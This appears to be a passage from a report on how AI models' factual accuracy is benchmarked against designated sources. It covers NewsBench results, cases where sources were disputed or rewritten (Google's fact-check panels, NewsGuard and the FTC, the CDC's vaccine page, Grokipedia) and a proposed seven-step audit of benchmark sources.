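The AI judge for claims was weaker than the one for sources. It matched the experts' final labels on 74% of the test claims. Approving every claim would have matched about 80%, but would have caught no errors. The published success rates imply that the judge rejected roughly a quarter of the claims the experts accepted.

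A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these rejected claims and found that in 60% of them the judge's label was right or the claim was ambiguous. One answer, for example, said that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Forum AI adds this 60% to the errors that the experts had also marked, and concludes that about 85% of the judge's "false" labels were correct or defensible. That figure is somewhat generous, because under the experts' rule an ambiguous claim should count as true.

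Forum AI's launch announcement, *Introducing NewsBench*, reports that the judges reached 86% agreement with the experts. The judge for claims did considerably worse than that.

### Source quality and false claims in four models

Forum AI put the same 3,135 prompts to four models and published results as of 10 May 2026. Almost half of the prompts came from real users on sites such as Reddit, and experts or language models wrote the rest.

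| | Source quality | Answers with no false claim | Claims per answer | Claims judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 81.5 | 58.9% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 78.8 | 75.4% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 74.3 | 91.1% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| **Grok 4.3** | 73.7 | 57.1% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

Claude had the best sources, but about four in ten of its answers contained a false claim. GPT-5.5 made by far the fewest false claims, though its sources were nearly the worst. An evaluator who judged accuracy by source quality would have ranked GPT-5.5 third.

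According to the launch announcement, GPT-5.5 lost points because it often cited state-controlled and commercial sites. On foreign policy, 51% of its answers cited at least one state-controlled outlet. But a poor source can be right about a simple fact. In another of the announcement's examples, a user asked what form of government the United States has, and Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid. The tabloid was probably right about that.

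A model can also make mistakes that its sources did not. NPR attributed two quotations about campaign strategy to Adelita Grijalva, but Claude attributed them to Raul Grijalva, a member of Congress who had died months earlier. Many of the errors about finance were similarly small, such as a share price off by a few dollars or a date off by one day. Citing better outlets would not have prevented these errors if the model copied the details incorrectly.

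The share of answers without a false claim also depends on how much a model writes. If a share p of a model's claims is false and the errors fall at random, an answer with n claims has no false ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This formula gives 47% for Claude, 70% for Gemini, 89% for GPT-5.5 and 50% for Grok. The actual figures are all higher, which suggests that errors cluster in the same answers, but they rank the models in nearly the same order as the formula does.

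Answer length matters most in the comparison of Gemini with Grok. They are 18 points apart on error-free answers, but their rates of false claims are close, at 3.07% and 3.62%. If Gemini had made 19 claims per answer at the same error rate, the formula would have put its share of error-free answers at 55%, not far above Grok's. Claude had a higher rate of false claims than Grok but slightly more error-free answers. A user who wants a short, reliable reply may care more about the share of error-free answers, while one who wants a detailed reply may care more about the rate of false claims.

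GPT-5.5 leads on both measures, so length does not explain its lead. A judge that wrongly rejected the same share of every model's claims would not explain it either. The judge flagged only 0.85% of GPT-5.5's claims, so that share could be at most 0.85%, far too small to account for the 3% to 4% it flagged in the others. That low rate also suggests that the test claims, a quarter of which the judge wrongly rejected, were much harder than the ones models usually make.

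The judge may still have been harsher on some models than on others. It ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so one of the four models was partly grading its own answers, and a model may well accept a mistake that it would make itself. The judge's access to the web should reduce this risk, and there is no direct evidence of favouritism. Forum AI could check by having another company's model judge the same claims. But even if 15% of the flags on Claude's answers were wrong, removing them would raise its error-free share only to about 65%, assuming the wrong flags were spread evenly and each was the only flag in its answer.

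### Why four models are too few

The four results include one clear exception, which is enough to show that good sourcing does not guarantee accuracy, but they cannot show how the two are related in general. The correlation between source quality and error-free answers is −0.31 when calculated from the scores and +0.2 when calculated from the rankings, so an evaluator could report either a negative or a positive relation from the same table. Without Grok, the accuracy ranking is the exact reverse of the source ranking.

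Chance alone could easily produce either pattern. There are 24 ways to rank four models, so if sourcing and accuracy were unrelated, the two rankings would match perfectly or be perfectly reversed one time in 12. *NewsBench* reasonably concludes only that evaluators should measure sourcing and accuracy separately.

When Forum AI publicised the results, it said that the answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were also the most likely to contain buried errors, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. The published averages cannot support this claim, because Claude could have made most of its mistakes in the answers with its weakest sources and still had the same two averages. To test the claim, Forum AI would have to compare well-sourced and poorly sourced answers from the same model, ideally to the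 same kinds of question. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Bloomberg that it would welcome a chance to review the data.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relation between how often six chatbots cited a source and how often they answered correctly. The rank correlation was 0.31, and a correlation at least that strong would occur 54% of the time if there were no relation. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and ranked third. The researchers conclude that citation frequency does not predict accuracy, but six chatbots are too few to rule out a fairly strong relation.

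### Faithful answers that count as errors

Suzgun and colleagues also recorded why answers were wrong, which is more informative than the correlation. Over two weeks in February 2026, they generated 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC reports in six languages and asked all six chatbots to answer them. The chatbots could use any source, but the right answer was whatever the BBC had reported, so the BBC was in effect the designated source.

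The chatbots gave 12,600 answers and got 1,497 wrong. Three language models sorted the errors by cause and attributed 490 (32.7%) to what the researchers call source divergence. In these cases, the chatbot had found a relevant source and reported it faithfully, but the source gave different details from the BBC. For example, a chatbot was marked wrong for relying on English-language maritime sources that put Indians at 10% to 12% of the world's merchant sailors, because a BBC Hindi article gave the figure as 7%.

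The study does not establish which figure is correct, and it did not need to, because it tested whether chatbots could find specific facts in the day's news. But a reader who takes the score as a measure of truthfulness would count the chatbot as wrong about Indian sailors when it may have been right. If all 490 answers were correct, overall accuracy would rise from 88.1% to 92.0%. The true effect is probably much smaller, because many of these chatbots had answered a slightly different question, for instance by giving a figure for crude oil imports when asked about all imports.

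Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other five languages, and chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi outlet. An evaluator who used the English sources as the standard would presumably find a smaller gap, because the chatbots were already relying on them. Whether that standard would be fairer depends on which sources report Indian news accurately, and we can't determine that by measuring agreement.

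Agreement with a source is also weak evidence that a model used it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet matched the BBC on 90.4% of the questions without ever citing it, and GPT-5 matched it on 85.0% while citing it in 0.2% of its answers. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site, so both models presumably found the same facts elsewhere. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that many of the BBC's facts were not unique to the BBC. It is weaker than independent confirmation, though, because some of the other outlets may have copied the BBC or used the same agency reports.

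A high rate of agreement may not hold for badly phrased questions. When the researchers added a small false premise to the questions, chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on the normal versions scored between 19% and 70%. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

### Wrong verdicts with the right evidence

In Suzgun and colleagues' study, over 70% of the errors arose because a chatbot found the wrong source or no useful source. This might suggest that a model with the right documents will be accurate. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by giving an automated fact-checker, built on a small publicly available model, document collections that contained little except the evidence it needed. The reference evidence was enough to settle 228 of the 293 claims it had to check.

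A single search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims. The system still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that it should have called true or false, even though it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model gave no verdict, and in the other 18 the system's own safety checks overturned the model's verdict.

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system found the sentence that contradicts this, and the model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, a safety check changed the verdict to "not enough information". A score based on agreement would count this as a failure to match the source, although the model had read the source correctly.

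The safety checks lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, by six points to 65.0%. Balanced accuracy was 57.6%, so the choice of measure changed the score more than the safety checks did. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with full ones, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by a further 17 to 29 points. Finding the right source is evidently still the harder part for a small model. But ten models from eight families also declined to decide, or had verdicts overturned, when they all received the same evidence, so these failures are not limited to one model.

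## What happens when the chosen source is attacked or rewritten

A fidelity score depends on a source that other people can investigate, rewrite or buy. Critics argue that designating sources only turns disputes about facts into disputes about sources. Defenders reply that this is an improvement, because disputes over a few sources are fewer and more visible than disputes over every model answer. Several conflicts since 2017 offer some evidence about who is right.

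### Google's "reviewed claims" panel

In November 2017, Google began showing fact-checks next to search results for the names of some news publishers. People who searched for the *Daily Caller*, a conservative American site, could open a tab called "reviewed claims" and read verdicts on claims the site had supposedly made. The verdicts came from outside fact-checkers that Google's algorithm had classed as authoritative. Publishers complained in January 2018, and Google soon removed the panel, blaming bugs.

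Lurie and Mustafaraj, in *‘Highly Partisan’ and ‘Blatantly Wrong’*, examined the panels that same month. They searched for 1,150 sites from existing lists of partisan or unreliable publishers and found panels for 59 of them. The panels held 221 fact-checks, many of them repeated, and 128 neither named nor linked to the publisher they appeared under. They concluded that Google had used a program, without disclosing that it did so, to pair publishers' articles with existing fact-checks of similar claims.

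Some of the pairings were plainly bad. The *Daily Caller* had reported that Robert Mueller, who was investigating the Trump campaign's links with Russia, had hired a donor to Hillary Clinton. Google attached a *Washington Post* fact-check of a claim the article did not make, that Mueller's staff "are all Hillary Clinton supporters". The *Post* said it had never mentioned the *Daily Caller* and could not explain the match. Another conservative site, the *Federalist*, had mentioned an old allegation against Bill Clinton in one sentence. Google paired it with a Snopes article on whether Oxford University had expelled Clinton over it. The *Federalist* accepted Snopes's conclusion and had never claimed otherwise.

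Lurie and Mustafaraj are more hesitant about the first example than the *Daily Caller* was. The *Post*'s article also explained why lawyers' donations do not prove bias, and the *Daily Caller* had quoted a politician who suggested that they might. It is hard to decide whether a fact-check is relevant to an article that only hints at a claim, and Google had published no rule for deciding.

The publishers' main complaint, that Google was deliberately targeting conservatives, had much less support. The *Daily Caller* pointed out that Vox, Slate and other left-leaning sites had no panel, but neither did the conservative *National Review* and *Washington Times*, and the left-leaning Palmer Report and Upworthy did have one. Lurie and Mustafaraj found no evidence of deliberate targeting. Their list does include 31 right-leaning sites and only 14 left-leaning ones, plus 14 in a category for conspiracy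 theories, pseudoscience and fake news. These counts aren't enough to tell whether Google targeted conservatives, because the paper doesn't give how many right-leaning and left-leaning sites were searched.

Google decided whether to show a panel based on the share of a publisher's articles that had been fact-checked, so a site that published a lot was less likely to get one. A claim that a fact-checker had rated true counted toward that share as much as one rated "Pants on Fire". Google explained on a help page that a panel did not mean a publisher was inaccurate, but few people who saw one would have known that.

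If an evaluator had used the panels to test what models know about publishers, a model would have earned a point for saying that the *Daily Caller* had accused Mueller of hiring only Clinton supporters, and lost one for correctly denying it. The *Post*'s verdict on the claim itself may still have been sound. FactCheckQA avoids this mistake because its questions do not attribute claims to publishers, but any test that uses a program to match claims with fact-checks can repeat it, as the false matches between Snopes and PolitiFact showed.

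The complaints fit the critics' prediction fairly well. The publishers argued about relevance, attribution and Google's motives, and some called individual fact-checkers partisan, but few rejected fact-checking as a whole. Removing the panel ended the dispute but left these questions unanswered. It also removed the 93 fact-checks that did mention or link to the publisher.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

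NewsGuard's opponents had far more power than Google's. On 20 May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sent NewsGuard a legal demand for records of its methods, ratings, customers and finances since 2018. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, had already written on X that NewsGuard "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media.

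Ferguson, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, describes the case as an ordinary competition inquiry. Advertising agencies are supposed to compete, so an agreement among them to keep their clients' money away from the same list of outlets could be an illegal boycott, no matter who wrote the list. Ferguson argued that the FTC had not singled out NewsGuard, because it had 16 other demands outstanding in the same investigation. NewsGuard argued that the demand was retaliation for its journalism, which the First Amendment protects. It said that complying had cost it more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

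This theory does not require the FTC to show that NewsGuard has rated any outlet wrongly, because a list's accuracy does not determine whether a boycott based on it is legal. The dispute is now mostly about whether competing companies may rely on the same source, and partly about whether NewsGuard is a good one, rather than about facts.

The FTC's remedy goes further than banning agreements between competitors. In June 2025 it let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on condition that the merged company did not direct advertising according to outlets' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax, GB News and a group that included the conservative organisation CPAC objected that this might not be enough, and in September the FTC expanded the definition of such viewpoints to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".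 According to R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, Newsmax had a low score from NewsGuard and asked the FTC in its comment to make sure the condition covered NewsGuard. Newsmax therefore helped to restrict the use of ratings on which it had scored poorly.

Three more agencies accepted similar terms in April 2026. The *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, bars the agency from using lists of approved or excluded publishers based on views about veracity or on journalistic standards set by a third party. Dentsu may use such a list if an advertiser expressly asks for it, but may not offer that list to other clients. The order lasts ten years and exempts fraudulent content from the ban. Dentsu did not admit wrongdoing. The FTC has since reached a similar, court-approved settlement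 with Havas, the last of the six biggest agencies.

The wording seems broad enough to cover a list based on fact-checkers' verdicts as well as one based on NewsGuard's scores. Under it, a judgement about whether news is true also counts as a kind of political viewpoint. If that classification spread beyond advertising, it would undermine every certifier, however careful its methods.

The FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard in mid-April 2026, after the company had handed over more than 41,000 pages. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC told the court that it no longer needed the records because of the settlements. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made its position worse by stopping agencies from buying its ratings. A judge refused to block the Omnicom condition while the lawsuit continued, finding that NewsGuard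 had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. The appeal judges were still asking its lawyer about the nature of the harm in October, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. R Street's headline is therefore premature, though R Street acknowledges in the article that the restrictions remain in force.

The orders apply to buying advertising, so researchers and AI developers can still use NewsGuard's scores, and a model graded on them would still earn points for citing the same sites. Ferguson notes that NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed its speech in the nine months after the demand arrived. He meant this as an argument against the company, but it is also mild evidence that the pressure did not change its ratings. It is harder to say whether they will withstand a long loss of income. A rater with fewer customers may have to update its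 scores less often, and one that fears another investigation may hesitate to fail a well-connected outlet. An evaluator who saw only the scores could not tell whether an outlet had improved or the rater had been afraid to fail it.

### An order for "truth-seeking" models

The US government has also tried to require truthfulness without choosing any sources. The Trump administration's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking". Under the second, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

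The order does not define "reliable information", list any sources or appoint anyone to decide what is true. It does describe incorporating ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of an ideology that distorts AI models' output. A company that wants federal contracts can probably guess from this which answers might cause trouble, but the order gives it no source for checking which answers are right.

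*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued by the White House budget office (OMB) on 11 December 2025, sets out a procedure but leaves the standard open, so each agency must decide whether a model complies. The agency must ask the seller for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. It can also ask about the model's hidden instructions, including how the model should respond when reliable information is contradictory, and request its scores on tests of honesty or accuracy.

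Those tests have to compare the model's answers with a standard. If a seller submits a score from a test like FactCheckQA, certified fact-checkers become the standard for that purchase. If it submits a TruthfulQA score, the standard is the judgement of a few researchers. A test can therefore make designated sources the standard again, and the seller can choose which test to submit. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves.

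It is hard to predict which answers would be rewarded. Suppose an agency's staff ask a model whether Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. "Nobody knows" seems to follow the order's wording, since the information is incomplete and contradictory. But the White House presents a leak as the true origin on its website, and an official who relied on that page could report "nobody knows" as a violation. Another official could report a flat "yes" for hiding the uncertainty. The guidance provides a way to complain in both cases but no rule for deciding who is right. The problem nearly disappears for narrower tasks, such as the budget office's example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, because an agency could check the summary against its own records.

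Later rules have made the duty more consequential. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, proposed a contract clause that required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance. The June draft dropped that qualifier and required them to ensure it, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections to the draft, and the principles were one of the disputed points (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA took some of the comments into account and issued a policy for immediate use around 1 October (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The Pentagon issued its own guidance on the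 two principles later that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

A company that breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model, so it would be useful to know in advance what counts as true. One advantage of the order's vagueness is that no official list of sources exists for a later administration to capture or rewrite. But an agency head can still reject an answer without having to defend a choice of sources.

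### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Most evaluators would have chosen an official source like the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) without much thought. In November 2025, the CDC reversed its position on vaccines and autism. The agency had stated on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. It now said that this claim was not based on evidence, because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism.

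Large studies had found no link. The change altered the standard of proof but left those studies as informative as before. No study can rule out every possible effect, so under the new standard hardly any claim that one thing does not cause another would count as evidence-based.

Before the change, an evaluator using this page to score models would mark a model right for answering "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism, and wrong for saying the question was still open. After the change, the scores would be reversed. Two evaluators who chose the same page but downloaded it a month apart could therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders. The CDC also kept its old statement as a heading, with an asterisk, so a program that read only the headings might miss the change.

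PolitiFact's withdrawal of its verdict on the claim that the virus was man-made looks very similar. Both organisations replaced a firm denial with a statement of uncertainty, and both changes would affect a fidelity score in the same way. But PolitiFact acted after scientists had disputed its argument, and it explained its reasons at length. An evaluator can tell a correction from a corruption only by examining such reasons, which means judging the claim as well as the source. This makes the third position much stronger here than it is for routine questions.

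Certification would not have helped much, because the fact-checkers' networks do not inspect government agencies and *NewsBench* exempts official records from its warning about state control. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested also favoured government sources over all others, so a model that searches the web may give a rewritten official page the same weight as the earlier version. An evaluator who had chosen several health authorities would at least have noticed that they now disagreed.

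### Sources that belong to a developer or a state

An evaluator can also choose a source that the model's owner controls. In October 2025 xAI, the company that makes Grok, launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia with articles written by Grok. If an evaluator used Grokipedia to grade Grok, the model would earn points when its answers matched articles that Grok wrote.

In a made-up example, Grok and a rival model answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and Grok gets 90 right and the rival 95. Grok's encyclopedia repeats eight of Grok's ten mistakes and is otherwise correct. The rival answers those eight questions correctly and makes its five mistakes elsewhere. Measured by agreement with the encyclopedia, Grok would score 98 and the rival 87, which reverses their ranking.

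| | Right answers | Answers that match the encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok** | 90 | 98 |
| **Rival** | 95 | 87 |

Although the encyclopedia is 92% accurate, the less truthful model scores 11 points higher when graded against it. An independent source with the same error rate would do less harm, because its mistakes would not be concentrated on the questions that one of the models gets wrong.

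Researchers who judge Grokipedia by comparing its sources with Wikipedia's need a standard for rating those sources. If they use Wikipedia's perennial sources list, Wikipedia has an advantage, because its editors wrote the list and remove citations that conflict with it. A poor result for Grokipedia would still be informative if it cited sites that nearly every rater rejects, but less so if the gap came mainly from outlets like Fox News or Common Dreams, on which raters disagree.

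NewsGuard is in the same position as Grok's developer, because its chatbot would do extremely well on a test that used NewsGuard's own list of approved publishers.

China's government can control the standard for models it does not own. Rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" in their output and to train on data from lawful sources. The state therefore influences both what a model learns and what it may answer. A model scored on compliance would be rewarded for giving the official position on a sensitive subject, or for declining to discuss it, regardless of the evidence. Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that a government might capture the bodies that judge AI systems' truthfulness, but China's government was in charge of the standard from the start.

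This could affect users elsewhere, because the best models with publicly available weights are Chinese. The US budget office lets agencies ask sellers whether they changed a model to comply with a foreign government's rules, and whether any of its training took place abroad. Any evaluator could sensibly ask the same questions. A model's scores on arithmetic or geography would not reveal such changes, since the official answers on those subjects are usually correct.

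### Whether disputes over sources are fewer and more visible

These three problems affect a score differently. An attack from outside, like the FTC's on NewsGuard, can weaken the organisation that maintains the labels without changing any of them. A change from within, like the CDC's, can suddenly reverse a label even though neither the model nor the evidence has changed. When the party being measured owns the source, the labels may never change, because they were biased in its favour from the start.

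Different problems with a source call for different defences. A dated copy protects an evaluator against an unannounced rewrite, but not against bias already in the source when it was copied. An independent second source exposes both problems, but it would not reveal that a rater had become timid under pressure if the other raters were under the same pressure. This is a realistic worry because the FTC's investigation covered several rating organisations, including the Global Disinformation Index.

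Designating sources does lead to fewer disputes, as its defenders say, but each dispute has much larger consequences. One lawsuit over NewsGuard now covers what could have been thousands of separate arguments about individual outlets. Snopes had written 113 of the 171 different fact-checks in Google's panels, so a successful campaign against Snopes alone would have removed two-thirds of them. Designated sources also give opponents a clear target, whereas nobody can lobby against thousands of separate judgements. Newsmax needed only one 14-page comment to influence how the largest advertising group may use ratings.

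These disputes are more visible only in some cases. The conflict over NewsGuard has produced court filings, a published order and the text of the settlements, so anyone can read both sides' arguments. The dispute over Google's panel became public only because publishers happened to notice bad matches, and Google never fully explained how the panel worked. The CDC changed a public page, where journalists and doctors could see the new text, but a program that downloads reference documents would have stored it without flagging the change. In China, people have little opportunity to contest the official standard in public, so designating a source can hide a dispute.

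The executive order is a useful comparison because it names no reference sources. Disputes under it will start with individual answers that users report to agencies and sellers, and much of the argument will presumably happen in private correspondence about contracts. Outsiders would find it far harder to follow than the case against NewsGuard. This supports the defenders' view that named sources make disagreements easier to see, provided the evaluator publishes the list and neither the model's developer nor a government can change it unnoticed.

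## How the choice of sources can be audited

Outsiders learned about the flaws in Google's "reviewed claims" panel only because publishers happened to notice them. An audit is a more systematic way to find such problems. The table lists seven steps that someone unconnected to the evaluator could carry out. The failure conditions are suggestions, and an evaluator who fails a step can often fix the problem or narrow the claim.

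| Step | Data needed | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Disclosure** | The source list with its version and date, the certifier and its funding, and the reasons for including or excluding sources | An outsider cannot rebuild the list from the stated rules |
| **2. Coverage** | The topic, country, party and verdict of each claim | The evaluator draws conclusions about a group with too few claims |
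| **3. Agreement** | A second set of sources' verdicts on the same claims | The share of contradictions is more than half the gap between two models that the evaluator ranks |
| **4. Substitution test** | Each model's answers and the second set of labels | Two models change places by more than chance would explain |
| **5. Cut-offs and label rules** | The original verdicts or scores, before conversion | The ranking holds under only one of several reasonable rules |
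| **6. Corrections** | A link to each verdict and a dated log of changes | A verdict that its publisher has withdrawn still counts |
| **7. Appeal** | The written procedure and a record of past challenges | Outsiders cannot challenge a source, or only the person who chose it can decide |

### Whether the evaluator used the published list

*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) discloses its sources fairly well. It names the ten news outlets its researchers chose and explains that they wanted trusted outlets with a rough political balance. They chose four on the left, three in the centre and three on the right. But they judged the outlets' leanings and factual standards from charts by AllSides and Ad Fontes, then cross-checked them with Ground News, which combines other ratings. An auditor would also have to examine those raters and find out which edition of each chart the researchers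 used.

A published list can also have little effect on which sources a system uses. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. In one mode, a Google model searched the web with instructions to prefer a list of trusted domains. Adding the list raised the share of citations to those domains only from 12% to 21%, so an auditor who read only the instructions would have been wrong about where most citations came from. The equivalent check for a benchmark is to draw a random sample of labels and confirm that each came from a listed publisher.

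### Coverage and agreement

A benchmark may contain thousands of claims but very few on a particular subject. The margin of error for a success rate p on n claims is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 claims, 10 for 100, and 18 for 30. An auditor who finds only 30 climate claims should ask the evaluator to drop any conclusion about climate.

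A collection with more false claims from one party isn't necessarily biased, because that party may have made more of them. But if most of the true claims come from one party and most of the false ones from the other, a model could score well by judging each claim only by its party. The auditor should count the true and false claims from each party, and check whether the model does well on each party's claims separately.

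To check agreement, the auditor needs a second verdict on the same claims. Published fact-checks rarely overlap, so the auditor usually has to pay for a blind recheck of a random sample. The sample doesn't have to be huge. If a recheck of 300 claims finds no contradictions, the true contradiction rate is probably below 1%, because the upper limit when none are found is about 3 divided by the sample size.

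The share of claims on which the sources contradict each other may be enough to show that swapping sources would not change a ranking. A swap can change the gap between two models' plain accuracy by at most twice that share, though this shortcut does not work for balanced accuracy. If the models are 4 points apart in plain accuracy and the sources contradict each other on 1% of the claims, the models cannot change places. At 3% they could, and the auditor has to look at the models' answers to find out.

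### The substitution test

An auditor can run the substitution test in two ways. Keeping the claims and replacing only the labels isolates the effect of the verdicts. Replacing the whole collection with the second source's own claims also brings in selection, which is where fact-checkers differ most. For models X and Y and sources A and B, the result to report is the change in the gap between the models:

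change in gap = (X's score under A − Y's score under A) − (X's score under B − Y's score under B)

To check whether the change could be due to chance, the auditor can randomly resample the claims thousands of times, allowing repeats, and recalculate the change each time. If the middle 95% of the results excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Nobody seems to have published this test for a benchmark based on fact-checkers' verdicts. The closest example comes from a different task, finding personal information such as names and phone numbers in text. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) studied a benchmark in six languages. Two annotators had independently labelled nearly every text, and their work was combined to produce the official labels. Experts had also labelled about a tenth of the texts from scratch, which provided a second standard. The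 researchers scored each annotator's work as if it were a model's output, comparing it with both standards on 2,628 texts. They used F1, which penalises both missed items and false alarms.

| | Score against official labels | Score against expert labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator A** | 91.62 | 86.67 | −4.95 |
| **Annotator B** | 88.79 | 86.79 | −2.00 |
| **A's lead** | 2.83 | −0.12 | −2.95 |

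Annotator A no longer led under the expert labels, and the change in the gap was too large to attribute to chance. In Hindi, A went from 3.97 points ahead to 1.30 points behind, though the 1.30-point gap could be due to chance.

A software default caused this. When the annotators disagreed and nobody resolved the disagreement, the software kept A's version 98.7% of the time. A was therefore graded partly against its own work, as Grok would be if an evaluator graded it against Grokipedia. An auditor can detect this easily by counting how often the official labels match each contributor's. Here they matched A's on 83.4% of the texts and B's on 76.1%, while the expert labels matched each on about 70.5%. Kulshreshtha and colleagues scored people's work, so the effect on models could be larger or smaller.

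*AcuityBench* (2026), a test of whether models can judge how urgently a patient needs care, removed each of its five sources of questions in turn and ranked the models again. For three of the sources, no model moved more than one place. But removing a set of Reddit posts dropped GPT-5-mini from third to eighth, and leaving out one source changed scores by up to 13.5 points. An evaluator without the Reddit posts would have had no reason to suspect that the ranking depended on them.

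Changing the reference can also make almost no difference. In *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026), a test of open-ended writing in Khmer, researchers scored 19 models against various selections from a large pool of reference answers. The rankings correlated at 0.95 to 1.00 with the ranking from the full pool. This suggests that the pool was large enough, but it is weaker evidence that its source was sound, because a bias running through the whole pool would have affected every ranking in the same way.

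### Cut-offs in two studies of AI search

In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analysed 366,087 citations by 12 search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Yang measured the quality of news outlets with the combined scores from Lin and colleagues and counted 0.5 or more as high quality. By this standard, 96% of OpenAI's rated news citations were high quality, compared with 92% of Google's and 90% of Perplexity's. At the more common cut-off of 0.60, Fox News and Common Dreams would move from high quality to low. About 19% of the news citations went to outlets with no score, so how unrated outlets are treated could matter more than the cut-off.

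The same problem arises with political leaning. Yang scored outlets from −1 to 1, based on whether Democrats or Republicans on Twitter share their links, and classified those below −0.33 as left-leaning. PolitiFact scores −0.3 on that scale, so Yang's study would have counted it as centrist. DeVerna and colleagues describe the search models they tested as tending to cite left-leaning sources, and the source those models cited most was PolitiFact. Both studies also show the full spread of scores, so readers can apply their own cut-offs.

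### Finding wrong labels and challenging sources

An auditor who relies on publishers to withdraw verdicts will miss mistakes that nobody has reported. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, searched for mistakes in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks that test whether a document supports a statement. Four language models judged every example. When at least one disagreed with the official label, other AI judges assessed its reasoning. The researchers examined only the 344 examples where that reasoning passed every check, spending about four minutes on each.

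The researchers found that 117 of the 1,749 labels (6.7%) were wrong and another 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small specialised model, fell from second place to fifth out of nine, behind three models that had started within 4 points of it. The top model and the bottom four kept their places, so the changes mainly affected the ranking of models with similar scores.

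This method is biased because people saw only the labels that language models had disputed, so any mistake the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the data. The corrections may also have favoured models that reason like the ones that flagged the errors. Seo and colleagues left the four flagging models out of the ranking for this reason, but kept OpenAI's o1, although the related models o3-mini and GPT-4o were among the four. Having people also check a random sample of undisputed labels would help to measure the errors that the search missed.

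Label errors can change a ranking much more than this. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) covers systems that turn questions into database queries. After the researchers corrected a sample of the questions and answers, the systems' new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one.

Finding a wrong label is of little use if nobody has to act on it. An appeal procedure should specify who can complain, who decides and how long the decision takes, and whoever decides should not be the person who chose the source. *NewsBench*, for example, describes no way for Al Jazeera to contest its label as a state-controlled outlet.

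### A worked audit of FactCheckQA

FactCheckQA is a good benchmark to practise on because Bashlovkina and colleagues released the data and described their method in detail. This table applies the seven steps to what they published in 2023.

| Step | What the paper and data provide | What is missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | The certifier, the publisher of each claim, and examples of the label rules | The date of the certifier's list, its funding, and the full label rules | Partial pass |
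| **Coverage** | Counts by verdict, with countries and dates | Topics, parties, and languages other than English | Fails for topic and party |
| **Agreement** | One publisher's verdict per claim | A second verdict | Untested |
| **Substitution test** | Prompts and a scoring method that anyone can reuse | Scores against other sources | Untested |
| **Label rules** | The original wording of the verdicts | Scores under other rules | Untested |
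| **Corrections** | Links to the fact-checks | A procedure for withdrawn verdicts | Fail |
| **Appeal** | Nothing | A way to challenge a publisher or a label | Fail |

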